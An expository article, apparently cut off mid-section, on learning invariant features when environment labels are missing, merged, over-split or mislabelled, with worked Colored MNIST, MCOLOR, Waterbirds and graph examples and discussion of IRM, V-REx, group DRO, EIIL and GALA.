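# Learning invariant features when environment labels are missing or unreliable

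## What do invariance methods need environment labels for?

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train models that work under conditions different from those that produced their training data. For example, a diagnostic model may move from one hospital to another, and a model fitted to last year's records will be used on next year's. The ordinary way to train such a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training examples and minimises their average loss, called the risk, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM does not distinguish patterns that hold everywhere from those that held only in the training data. Invariant learning tries to keep only patterns that hold under all the recorded conditions, so most of its methods require a record of the conditions behind each example.

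Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrated the problem with pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, cite a more serious example, in which models for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs relied on the source of the image rather than the state of the lungs.

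More data of the same kind does not always help. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables: a cause $X_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$, a target $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one data set and 20 in another, least squares on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Least squares on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one data set and 0.95 in the other, and gives $X_1$ almost no weight. The regression on both variables predicts best as long as nothing interferes with $X_2$, but very badly once something does. Ahuja and colleagues proved, for a class of linear and polynomial models, that ERM keeps this bias even with unlimited data when the misleading feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. When only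 the distribution of inputs changes and the label still depends on them in the same way (covariate shift), they found that neither ERM nor the invariance method was clearly better.

An environment is a set of examples gathered under the same conditions, such as one hospital or one year. An environment label records which environment an example came from, and is separate from the target label, which the model predicts. An invariant feature has the same relation to the target label in every environment considered. A spurious feature predicts the target label in training, but its relation to that label changes between environments.

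### The constraint and the penalties

A neural network turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\Phi(x)$, and a classifier turns the representation into a prediction. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, wrote the invariance constraint in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2]$$

for every value $h$ and every pair of environments $e_1$, $e_2$. For a yes-or-no label the expected value fixes the whole distribution, so the constraint requires the label's distribution given the representation to be equal in all environments. Among all the patients whom the network represents by the same $h$, the share who are ill must be the same in hospital A as in hospital B.

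A representation that maps every input to the same value can satisfy the invariance constraint but is useless, so methods combine the constraint with the ordinary loss. The constraint also doesn't single out one good representation. Kim, Park and colleagues point out in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* that any subset of the invariant features satisfies it. For example, a model that recognises birds by their feet alone satisfies the constraint but fails on a bird whose feet are under water.

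Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced that search with an invariance penalty, a term added to the training loss that grows when the predictor behaves differently in different environments. Their practical version, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

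Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a scalar multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. A gradient of zero means no rescaling of the output would lower the risk in that environment. If the predictor is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, no single scale suits both and the penalty is positive. This test is weaker than the constraint itself. Creager and colleagues mention a later finding that on some non-linear data the penalty has several optima, some of which are not invariant.

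Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, compared the risks directly. Their V-REx objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ is the number of environments. A predictor that leans on a feature whose reliability varies will usually have risks that vary too. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives back ERM, and a large $\beta$ can push the risk up in the easiest environment to bring it level with the others. The weakness is that risks can differ for innocent reasons. If one hospital's diagnoses are simply noisier, a perfectly invariant predictor has a higher risk there, and V-REx penalises it. In simulated data of this kind Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did badly where IRM succeeded, while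 V-REx had the advantage when the mix of inputs shifted along with the spurious correlation.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss on the group where that loss is currently highest, $\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$. A group is a set of examples that a method or a person has formed and treats as an environment. Group DRO has no invariance condition, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used it against spurious features in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by choosing groups in which such a feature misleads the model.

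All of these objectives use environment labels only to decide which losses to average together. The model does not take the label as an input, and labels are not needed at test time. Without labels, all the losses go into a single average. V-REx then reduces to ERM because the variance of a single number is zero, and group DRO reduces to ERM because there is only one group. IRMv1 keeps its penalty term, but the ERM solution already makes this penalty zero, since otherwise rescaling the output would have lowered the loss.

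### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, to build a data set in which one can work through all this by hand. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, and flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

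| Agreement with the label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both pooled (equal sizes) | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the pooled data, which is the training data without environment labels, colour predicts an image's class better than shape does. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of colour are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or about 65 to 35. The most accurate rule therefore ignores shape and always follows colour, which makes it right for 85% of training images but 10% of test images.

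When the environments are kept separate, colour violates the constraint. The two classes are about equally common, so roughly 80% of red images have label 1 in the first environment and 90% in the second. Among images of the digits 5–9, 75% have label 1 in both environments.

The penalties measure the same difference. A predictor that gives probability 0.85 to the label matching the colour, the best that colour alone allows on pooled data, has a cross-entropy risk (the usual loss for classification) of 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second. A predictor that gives probability 0.75 to the label matching the shape has a risk of 0.56 in both. ERM selects the colour predictor because its total risk is lower, 0.85 against 1.12. V-REx adds $\beta$ times the variance of the risks, which is 0.0075 for the colour predictor and zero for the shape predictor, so it prefers shape to this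 colour predictor once $\beta$ exceeds about 37. IRMv1 penalises the squared gradient with respect to $w$ in each environment. For the colour predictor, the gradient is +0.087 in the first environment, where it is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident, so both environments add to the penalty. If the environments are merged, the two gradients cancel exactly, because the predictor is 85% confident and right 85% of the time, and the pooled data do not reveal that it is miscalibrated in each environment.

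The experimental results were close to this arithmetic. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% on the test. Krueger and colleagues reported 68.7% for V-REx, but only 22.3% for group DRO with the two training environments as its groups. The low figure for group DRO is expected, because the colour rule is right 80% of the time even in its worse training environment and shape is never right more than 75% of the time, so minimising the worst loss does not require dropping colour. Krueger and colleagues also mark some of the results in their comparison as tuned on the test set, which a user could not do for an unknown environment.

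### Waterbirds

Group DRO does much better when the groups isolate the examples on which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set to study this, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The researchers formed these groups by hand, knowing in advance that the background was the spurious feature, rather than collecting them under separate conditions.

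A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one point of average accuracy when groups are weighted by their training proportions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a fixed list of test groups. ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 76.9% with standard settings and to 86.0% when training stopped early. Stopping early matters because a large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is close to zero in all four groups, there is almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. They tuned the settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds within each class, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier without that balance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*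 (2025) also reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on Colored MNIST, and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

The invariance penalties of 2019 to 2021 have held up less well than the data sets. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes IRM and V-REx as performing poorly on the real data in DomainBed, a standard benchmark on which well-tuned ERM is a strong baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents an invariance objective as a natural choice when the environments change the spurious correlations but preserve a causal rule, and stresses that the result depends entirely on how the environments were designed.

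### Four situations

Real data sets seldom come with environments as convenient as those of Colored MNIST. They may have no environment labels, with or without useful side information. Any labels they do have may be partly wrong, or correct but too fine-grained or irrelevant.

Environment labels are often missing because whoever prepared the dataset discarded them. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Creager and colleagues also cite privacy rules and the difficulty of collecting the information. Splitting the pooled data at random does not recover the environments, since both halves follow the same distribution and colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in each. Splitting on an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky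 and colleagues warn that it may also destroy the invariant relation the method is meant to find. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) cites a result that recovering the real environments is infeasible without external information, and uses it to motivate methods that don't need them.

Side information means variables recorded with each example, such as the time, the place, or the device that took a medical image. Creager and colleagues observe that even plentiful side information may not determine how to divide the data into environments. If each image is recorded with a scanner number, for example, one could group the images by scanner, manufacturer or hospital, and each choice is a different guess about which groups the spurious correlation varies across.

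Environment labels are partly wrong when some examples are assigned to the wrong environment, or when the recorded variable is a proxy for the one that matters. Sagawa and colleagues tested a proxy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. This suggests that group DRO can tolerate a fair amount of error in its groups. But the experiment changed two things, so the eight-point loss could come from the proxy or from the extra splitting. It also used no invariance penalty, so it is weak evidence about IRMv1 or V-REx.

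Accurate environment labels can also fail to help. If every ward of every hospital counts as an environment, each average is taken over few patients, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that risks estimated from small groups are noisy and easy to overfit. Labels can also track a difference unrelated to the spurious feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classification, avoids this by deliberately varying the strength of the spurious correlations across its training environments, because IRM relies on that variation. If the Colored MNIST training images were instead grouped accurately by the writer of the digit, colour would agree with the class label about 85% of the time for each writer. Colour would then satisfy the invariance constraint as well as shape does, and the ordinary loss would favour colour.

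## Can invariant features be found from pooled data alone?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can, in general, work out the environments in a data set from the inputs and target labels alone. The argument starts from a small example with the same numbers as Colored MNIST.

### Two processes, one distribution

The example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, shape ($X_1$) and colour ($X_2$). In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, could have produced these data.

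The shape process generates the shape first, then a label that matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments. It then generates a colour that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape is therefore invariant and colour is spurious, as in Colored MNIST. The colour process generates the colour first, then a label that matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments. It then generates a shape that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so colour is invariant and shape is spurious.

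| | Both match the label | Only shape matches | Only colour matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape process, environment 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Shape process, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| **Shape process, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour process, environment 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Colour process, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
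| **Colour process, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Each entry for a single environment is a product, such as 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600, and each pooled entry is the average of the two above it. The pooled rows are identical. Because the two classes are equally common and behave symmetrically, these four numbers determine the whole distribution of features and labels.

The two processes produce the same pooled distribution, so an algorithm that sees only pooled data can't tell them apart, however many examples it gets. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that follows shape is then right 75% of the time under the shape process and 10% under the colour process. A model that follows colour is right 10% of the time under the shape process and 85% under the colour process. A model that ignores both features is right half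 the time under either process.

Environment labels remove the ambiguity because they show which feature's reliability changes. Pooling the data leaves only one distribution. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that invariance is a claim about several distributions, unlike a probability, which belongs to one.

### What the theorem rules out

Lin and colleagues then proved that the problem extends beyond this example. They define the invariant features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label, because the label's distribution given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. Their Theorem 1 states that for any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ with spurious features $X_s$ related to the label, a different process, with invariant features $X_v'$ and spurious features $X_s'$, generates the same $P(X,Y)$, and $X_v'$ includes at least one feature from $X_s$.

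The proof rests on the fact that one can factorise a joint distribution in any order:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\;P(Y \mid X_s)\;P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes how to generate the data with the roles reversed. The old spurious features come first, then a label drawn given those features, and then the old invariant feature drawn given both. The proof writes each step as a causal mechanism that passes a random number between 0 and 1 through the inverse of the relevant conditional distribution function, which is a standard way to sample from a distribution. If there are several invariant features, only one of them has to swap roles with the spurious ones.

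The proof rebuilds the pooled distribution but does not divide it into environments. The example suggests we could do this by making the newly spurious feature more reliable in one environment and less reliable in the other by the same amount, so that its average reliability does not change.

The theorem shows that no procedure using only pooled inputs and labels can guarantee finding the invariant features for every process that might have produced the data. Larger networks do not remove this limit. Better ways of forming groups do not either, because a partition computed from the inputs and labels adds no information to the pooled data. Lin and colleagues compare the result to similar ones in causal discovery and in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations, where several explanations also fit the data equally well.

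The theorem still allows a method to succeed if it makes an assumption that happens to be true. Lin and colleagues believe this explains the good results of earlier methods. Some of these methods assume that spurious features differ more between clusters of examples than causal features do, and others assume that an ordinary ERM model relies mostly on the spurious feature. The theorem gives no estimate of how often such assumptions fail on real data. Most people would correctly guess that shape is the invariant feature in Colored MNIST, but they would be using what they know about digits.

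### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

To test the argument, Lin and colleagues built a second data set, MCOLOR, from the colour process. Its coloured digits look like those of Colored MNIST, but the colour matches the label 85% of the time in every environment, while the shape matches it 80% and 70% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. The team ran the same methods on both data sets. EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, uses the errors of an ERM reference model to group the examples, then applies an invariance penalty across the groups. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

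| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |

On Colored MNIST alone, EIIL looks as good as IRM with the true environment labels. On MCOLOR its test accuracy falls to 17.8%, although its training accuracy hardly changes (72.5% and 74.0%). Both training accuracies are close to the 75% that shape allows, which suggests that EIIL learned shape on both data sets. This is expected because the pooled data have the same statistics in both. The reference model learns colour, the stronger predictor, and EIIL then forms groups in which colour looks unstable. EIIL therefore discards colour, which is correct on Colored MNIST but wrong on MCOLOR, where colour is the invariant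 feature. ERM uses colour on both data sets. Only IRM uses a different feature on each, because it is given environment labels that differ.

The averages in the last column are close to what the example predicts. A model that always follows colour should average 47.5% (10% and 85%), and one that always follows shape should average 42.5% (75% and 10%). All three methods without environment labels do well on one of the two data sets but worse than guessing on average, so testing EIIL only on Colored MNIST would not have revealed the problem.

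A simulation in the same paper varied how far EIIL's assumption held. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first of two periods and less often in the second. In one setting, the invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time and the spurious feature about 85% of the time overall. EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM. When the invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time and nothing else changed, EIIL scored 49.2% and ERM 25.8%. EIIL also beat ERM in the other four settings, where the spurious feature was at least about as reliable as the invariant one. Whether EIIL helped therefore depended on which feature was more reliable in the pooled data, and users cannot check that without knowing which feature is invariant.

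### The same problem in graphs

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) found a similar ambiguity in graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They studied artificial graphs made of two pieces, one invariant and one spurious. They described each environment by a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the invariant piece disagrees with the label and $\beta$ is the same probability for the spurious piece.

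With environment labels, the spurious piece is easy to spot in the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), since its error rate triples from the first to the second. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives (0.2, 0.2), and swapping the two pieces would leave this distribution unchanged. This is worse than the example with shape and colour, where a user who already knew that the invariant feature was the weaker predictor could still pick it out, because here the two pieces predict the label equally well.

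Creating artificial environments doesn't solve the problem either. Some methods cut each graph into a supposedly invariant piece and a supposedly spurious piece, then recombine pieces from different graphs. Chen and colleagues showed that if the method confuses the two, recombining graphs from environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) produces an environment (0.5, 0.15), in which the truly invariant piece predicts the label no better than a coin toss and the spurious piece still predicts it well.

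They also tested MoleOOD and GIL, two methods that infer environments for graphs, on two-piece graphs with three classes. The column headings below give how strongly each piece correlates with the label.

| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, plain network | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% | 61.8% |
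| ERM, interpretable network | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% | 64.6% |
| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% | 43.3% |
| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% | 64.5% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 79.2% |

MoleOOD did worse than ERM in every column, and its lowest score is close to the 33% expected from guessing. GIL averaged 2.7 points more than ERM on a plain network, although Chen and colleagues write that both methods did worse than ERM. GIL did no better than ERM on the interpretable network, which first selects a part of the graph and then classifies it. GIL's advantage therefore probably came from the architecture, and its inferred environments added little. On eight further data sets, six of them about drug molecules, MoleOOD averaged 61.8 and GIL 63.7, both below plain ERM's 65.8.

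### Two assumptions and a remaining gap

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that they argue are enough to make the invariant piece identifiable. The first, variation sufficiency, requires every spurious piece to have a different relation to the label in at least two training environments, while the invariant piece's relation to the label stays the same. The second, variation consistency, concerns which piece is more strongly correlated with the label. They write it as $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$ in every training environment, where $C$ and $S$ are the hidden variables behind the invariant and spurious pieces and $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The inequality alone is too weak, since (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) both satisfy it even though the stronger piece differs between them. Their explanation makes it clearer that they mean the same piece should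 be the stronger one in every environment, so that pooling cannot produce a tie.

GALA first trains an assistant model with ERM and divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If the assistant has learned the spurious part of the graph, that part agrees with the label in one set and disagrees in the other. GALA then looks for the part of the graph that examples of the same class have most in common across the two sets, and trains the classifier on that part. It scored 72.5% in the hardest setting, where ERM on a plain network scored 42.7% and a model given the right answer scored 78.4%. On the eight further data sets it averaged 73.6 against 65.8 for ERM, but most of that lead comes from a graph version of Colored MNIST, where it scored 68.9 against 21.6. On the other seven, its average lead was about two points.

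Chen and colleagues state that variation consistency also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the numbers do not support this. Colour is more reliable than shape in all four environments of that example, and in each of its two processes the spurious feature varies while the invariant one does not. Both processes therefore satisfy both assumptions and still give the same pooled data. The theorem behind GALA also requires that the two sets of graphs separate the spurious correlations. That condition supplies the missing information, but pooled data alone cannot confirm that it holds. The experiments do not settle the matter, because none of the four settings reverses the strengths of another. A direct test would compare a setting with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.9 and 0.7, as Lin and colleagues did with MCOLOR.

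Side information, such as the time each example was recorded, can also remove the ambiguity if it meets certain conditions.

### Difficulties that remain when the labels are known

Even with environment labels, a learner cannot detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every environment, as with the digits grouped by writer. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) similarly concludes that, in regression, environments that differ can identify the invariant predictors in some cases where similar environments cannot.

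*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this dependence. Its learner receives samples from every environment, labelled by environment, which is an easier setting than pooled data. The learner must recover the invariant part of the input, a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ in their spurious features. In the paper's main model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. If the multiples are the same in all environments, no amount of data can identify the invariant part.

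When the environments do differ, and the data are Gaussian and meet some regularity conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. The differences must also cover every spurious direction, and the condition that Zhou and colleagues use to guarantee this requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. They note that fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. In simulations with 20 features, of which 4 were invariant, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20%, which is what random selection would give, to 100%.

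Their other main result concerns computing time. They assume that no fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, can solve a certain search problem: finding a predictive combination of a few features hidden among many. Under that assumption, there are data sets, even with only two environments, where an exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not follow directly from established results. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves a related result under the more standard assumption that P ≠ NP. It shows that, even with two environments, no fast algorithm can always decide whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists.

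These are worst-case results, and Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of data on which efficient methods should work, including data in which the correlation between spurious features and the label changes visibly across environments. But the hard cases are no easier without environment labels, because an efficient method that solved them from pooled data could also solve the labelled versions by discarding the environment labels.

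The Colored MNIST experiments support the theory less strongly than the simulations do. When $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%, but ERM, which does not use environment labels, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM already led ERM by seven points at $\gamma = 0$, where the theory implies that the labels are useless, and its lead grew by only one point.

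## What do merging, over-splitting and wrong labels do to an invariance penalty?

Environment labels can divide a data set badly. Two hospitals may share one code, a clerk may type the wrong code, or every day may count as a separate environment. Merging environments and mislabelling examples at random both weaken the penalty on a spurious feature, but they don't add a penalty on invariant features. Environment-label errors that depend on the target label are worse because they can make an invariant feature look unstable. Splitting the data into very small groups makes every penalty noisy.

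### Merging environments

Suppose a group combines several environments. Among its examples with representation $\Phi(x)=h$, the probability of label 1 is

$$P(y=1 \mid h, \text{merged}) = \sum_e w_e(h)\, P(y=1 \mid h, e),$$

where $w_e(h)$ is the fraction of those examples that come from environment $e$. This is a weighted average. If the probability is the same in every environment, the average equals it too, whatever the weights, so a feature that is invariant in all the parts stays invariant in the merged group. The converse fails, because sets of different numbers can have the same average.

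The table uses three environments of equal size with equally common classes. Colour agrees with the label 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and shape agrees 75% of the time in all three. On the pooled data, the best colour predictor gives probability 0.8 to the matching label. The last column shows the $\beta$ above which the V-REx objective is lower for a shape predictor that gives probability 0.75 to the matching label.

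| Groups | Colour agreement in each group | Variance of the colour predictor's risks | $\beta$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.0128 | 14.5 |
| First two merged | 75%, 90% | 0.0108 | 17.9 |
| Outer two merged | 80%, 80% | 0 | No value is enough |

Merging the outer two environments makes the penalty on colour vanish. The IRMv1 penalty also vanishes, because the colour predictor is well calibrated in both groups, as it is on pooled data. The trained model then relies on colour again. Merging the first two environments does much less damage because a gap of 15 points remains between the groups.

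By the standard decomposition of variance, if we weight environments by size, the variance of their risks equals the variance between the merged groups plus the average variance within them. The penalty depends only on the part between groups. Merging environments in which the spurious feature behaves identically therefore does not weaken the penalty, and it gives each group more examples. But the user has to know which environments are alike. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call merging very hard in practice because one may know nothing in advance about how the spurious feature varies.

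### Labels that are wrong at random

Now take two environments of equal size in which colour agrees with the label at rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, and swap a share $q$ of the environment labels at random. Each recorded group is then a mixture, with agreement rates

$$(1-q)\,a_1 + q\,a_2 \quad\text{and}\quad q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_2.$$

The difference between them is $(1-2q)(a_1-a_2)$. The risks of any fixed predictor are averages over examples, so the gap between them shrinks by the same factor, and the V-REx penalty, a variance, shrinks by $(1-2q)^2$. For the two training environments of Colored MNIST this gives:

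| Share of labels swapped | Colour agreement in each group | Variance of the colour predictor's risks | $\beta$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 90% | 0.0075 | 37 |
| 5% | 80.5%, 89.5% | 0.0061 | 46 |
| 25% | 82.5%, 87.5% | 0.0019 | 148 |
| 50% | 85%, 85% | 0 | No value is enough |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gap halves and the penalty falls to a quarter of its original size. With half of them wrong, the groups are random halves of the pooled data. When more than half are wrong, the penalty grows again, because it depends on which examples are grouped together, not on the groups' names. IRMv1 follows the same pattern at this predictor because its gradients are also averages over examples.

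Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so random swaps do not push the model away from it. With unlimited data, a user who knew $q$ could fully correct for the swaps by multiplying $\beta$ by $1/(1-2q)^2$. With limited data, this corrects for them only partially, because the noise in the estimated risks does not shrink with the gap. Measuring a gap half as wide with the same relative precision takes about four times as many examples, consistent with the sample-size formula of Zhou and colleagues.

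The factor $(1-2q)$, which is close to 1 for small $q$, assumes that the two environments are equal in size. If one group is rare, examples mislabeled from the large group can outnumber its true members even when the error rate is low. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied this case by deliberately flipping environment labels. Their groups combine a class with an environment label, as in Waterbirds. They retrain a network's last layer, without an invariance penalty, after balancing the groups by either discarding examples from the large ones (downsampling) or giving more weight to the small ones (upweighting).

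In the paper's simulation, each of two minority groups holds 2% of the data and each of two majority groups holds 48%. If 5% of the environment labels flip, each recorded minority group contains correctly labeled examples making up 1.9% of the whole dataset and mislabeled majority examples making up 2.4%, so more than half of its examples are mislabeled. Downsampling should raise each minority group to 25% of the training data, but by the paper's formula it raises each true minority group to only about 11%. With 25% of labels flipped, the figure is about 3%, so downsampling has almost no effect.

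Stromberg and colleagues proved that downsampling and upweighting reach the same worst-group accuracy with unlimited data when the groups have symmetric distributions, equal covariance and means arranged in a parallelogram. As the share of flipped environment labels grows to one half, this accuracy falls smoothly to that of ERM. A simulation with 10,000 examples followed the same curve. They also report results on several public data sets, where their own method, which finds minority examples without environment labels, beat the best methods that use those labels once 5% of the labels were wrong.

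That comparison suggests that labels shouldn't be trusted just because most of them are correct. It doesn't measure how much IRMv1 or V-REx would lose, because the methods it tests reweight groups rather than penalise differences between them. The set-up also requires a small, clean, fully labelled set for choosing settings, which a user with unreliable labels may not have. Stromberg and colleagues suspect that such labelling errors are common. They cite a finding that human annotators got up to 40% of class labels wrong in some image data, and expect environment labels to be about as noisy.

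### Mistakes that depend on the class

Randomly swapped environment labels do less harm than labels whose errors depend on the outcome. Suppose a hospital record holds only the last place where a patient was treated, and hospitals transfer confirmed cases to a specialist centre. The recorded environment then depends on the diagnosis, which the model has to predict.

A small example shows the damage. Two classes are equally common, and a binary feature matches the label 75% of the time in each class. The true environments do not differ at all. The record, however, puts a class-1 example in group A with probability 0.6 and a class-0 example with probability 0.4, and everything else in group B. When the feature takes the value 1, Bayes' rule gives

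$$P(y=1 \mid x=1, A) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4} \approx 0.82,$$

$$P(y=1 \mid x=1, B) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.4}{0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 0.67.$$

The invariance constraint requires the probability of class 1 given the feature to be equal in both groups, so it rejects a feature that is in fact invariant. Every representation fails the constraint unless it determines the label exactly, because membership of group A multiplies the odds of class 1 by 1.5, whatever the input, and membership of group B divides them by 1.5. Even a representation that ignores the input fails, because 60% of group A and 40% of group B belong to class 1.

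The constraint also stops separating good features from bad ones. A colour that matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled data gives probabilities of 0.89 in A and 0.79 in B. The odds change by the same factor as they do for shape, but the probabilities change by 10 points rather than 15. A penalty on the difference in probabilities would favour colour only because it is the stronger predictor.

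V-REx and IRMv1 do not detect this violation. The feature is right 75% of the time in both classes, so changing the class mix affects neither the shape predictor's risk nor its gradient. A feature that is more reliable for one class than the other would produce different gradients in A and B, and usually different risks. These penalties are less sensitive than the full constraint only because they check less, so they can miss some class-dependent mistakes.

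If the mistakes depend only on the class, reweighting the examples so that every group has the same mix of classes restores the invariance, because the mistakes leave the feature's distribution within each class unchanged. Reweighting fails when the mistakes also depend on the features within a class, as they would if hospitals transferred only the patients whose scans looked worst. The formal condition that groups must meet to preserve invariance is covered with the choice of side information.

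### Splitting too finely

The opposite fault is to divide the data into so many groups that each has only a few examples. If a predictor's loss has variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, its average over $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Even a perfectly invariant predictor's estimated risks therefore differ between groups by chance, and V-REx penalises the difference.

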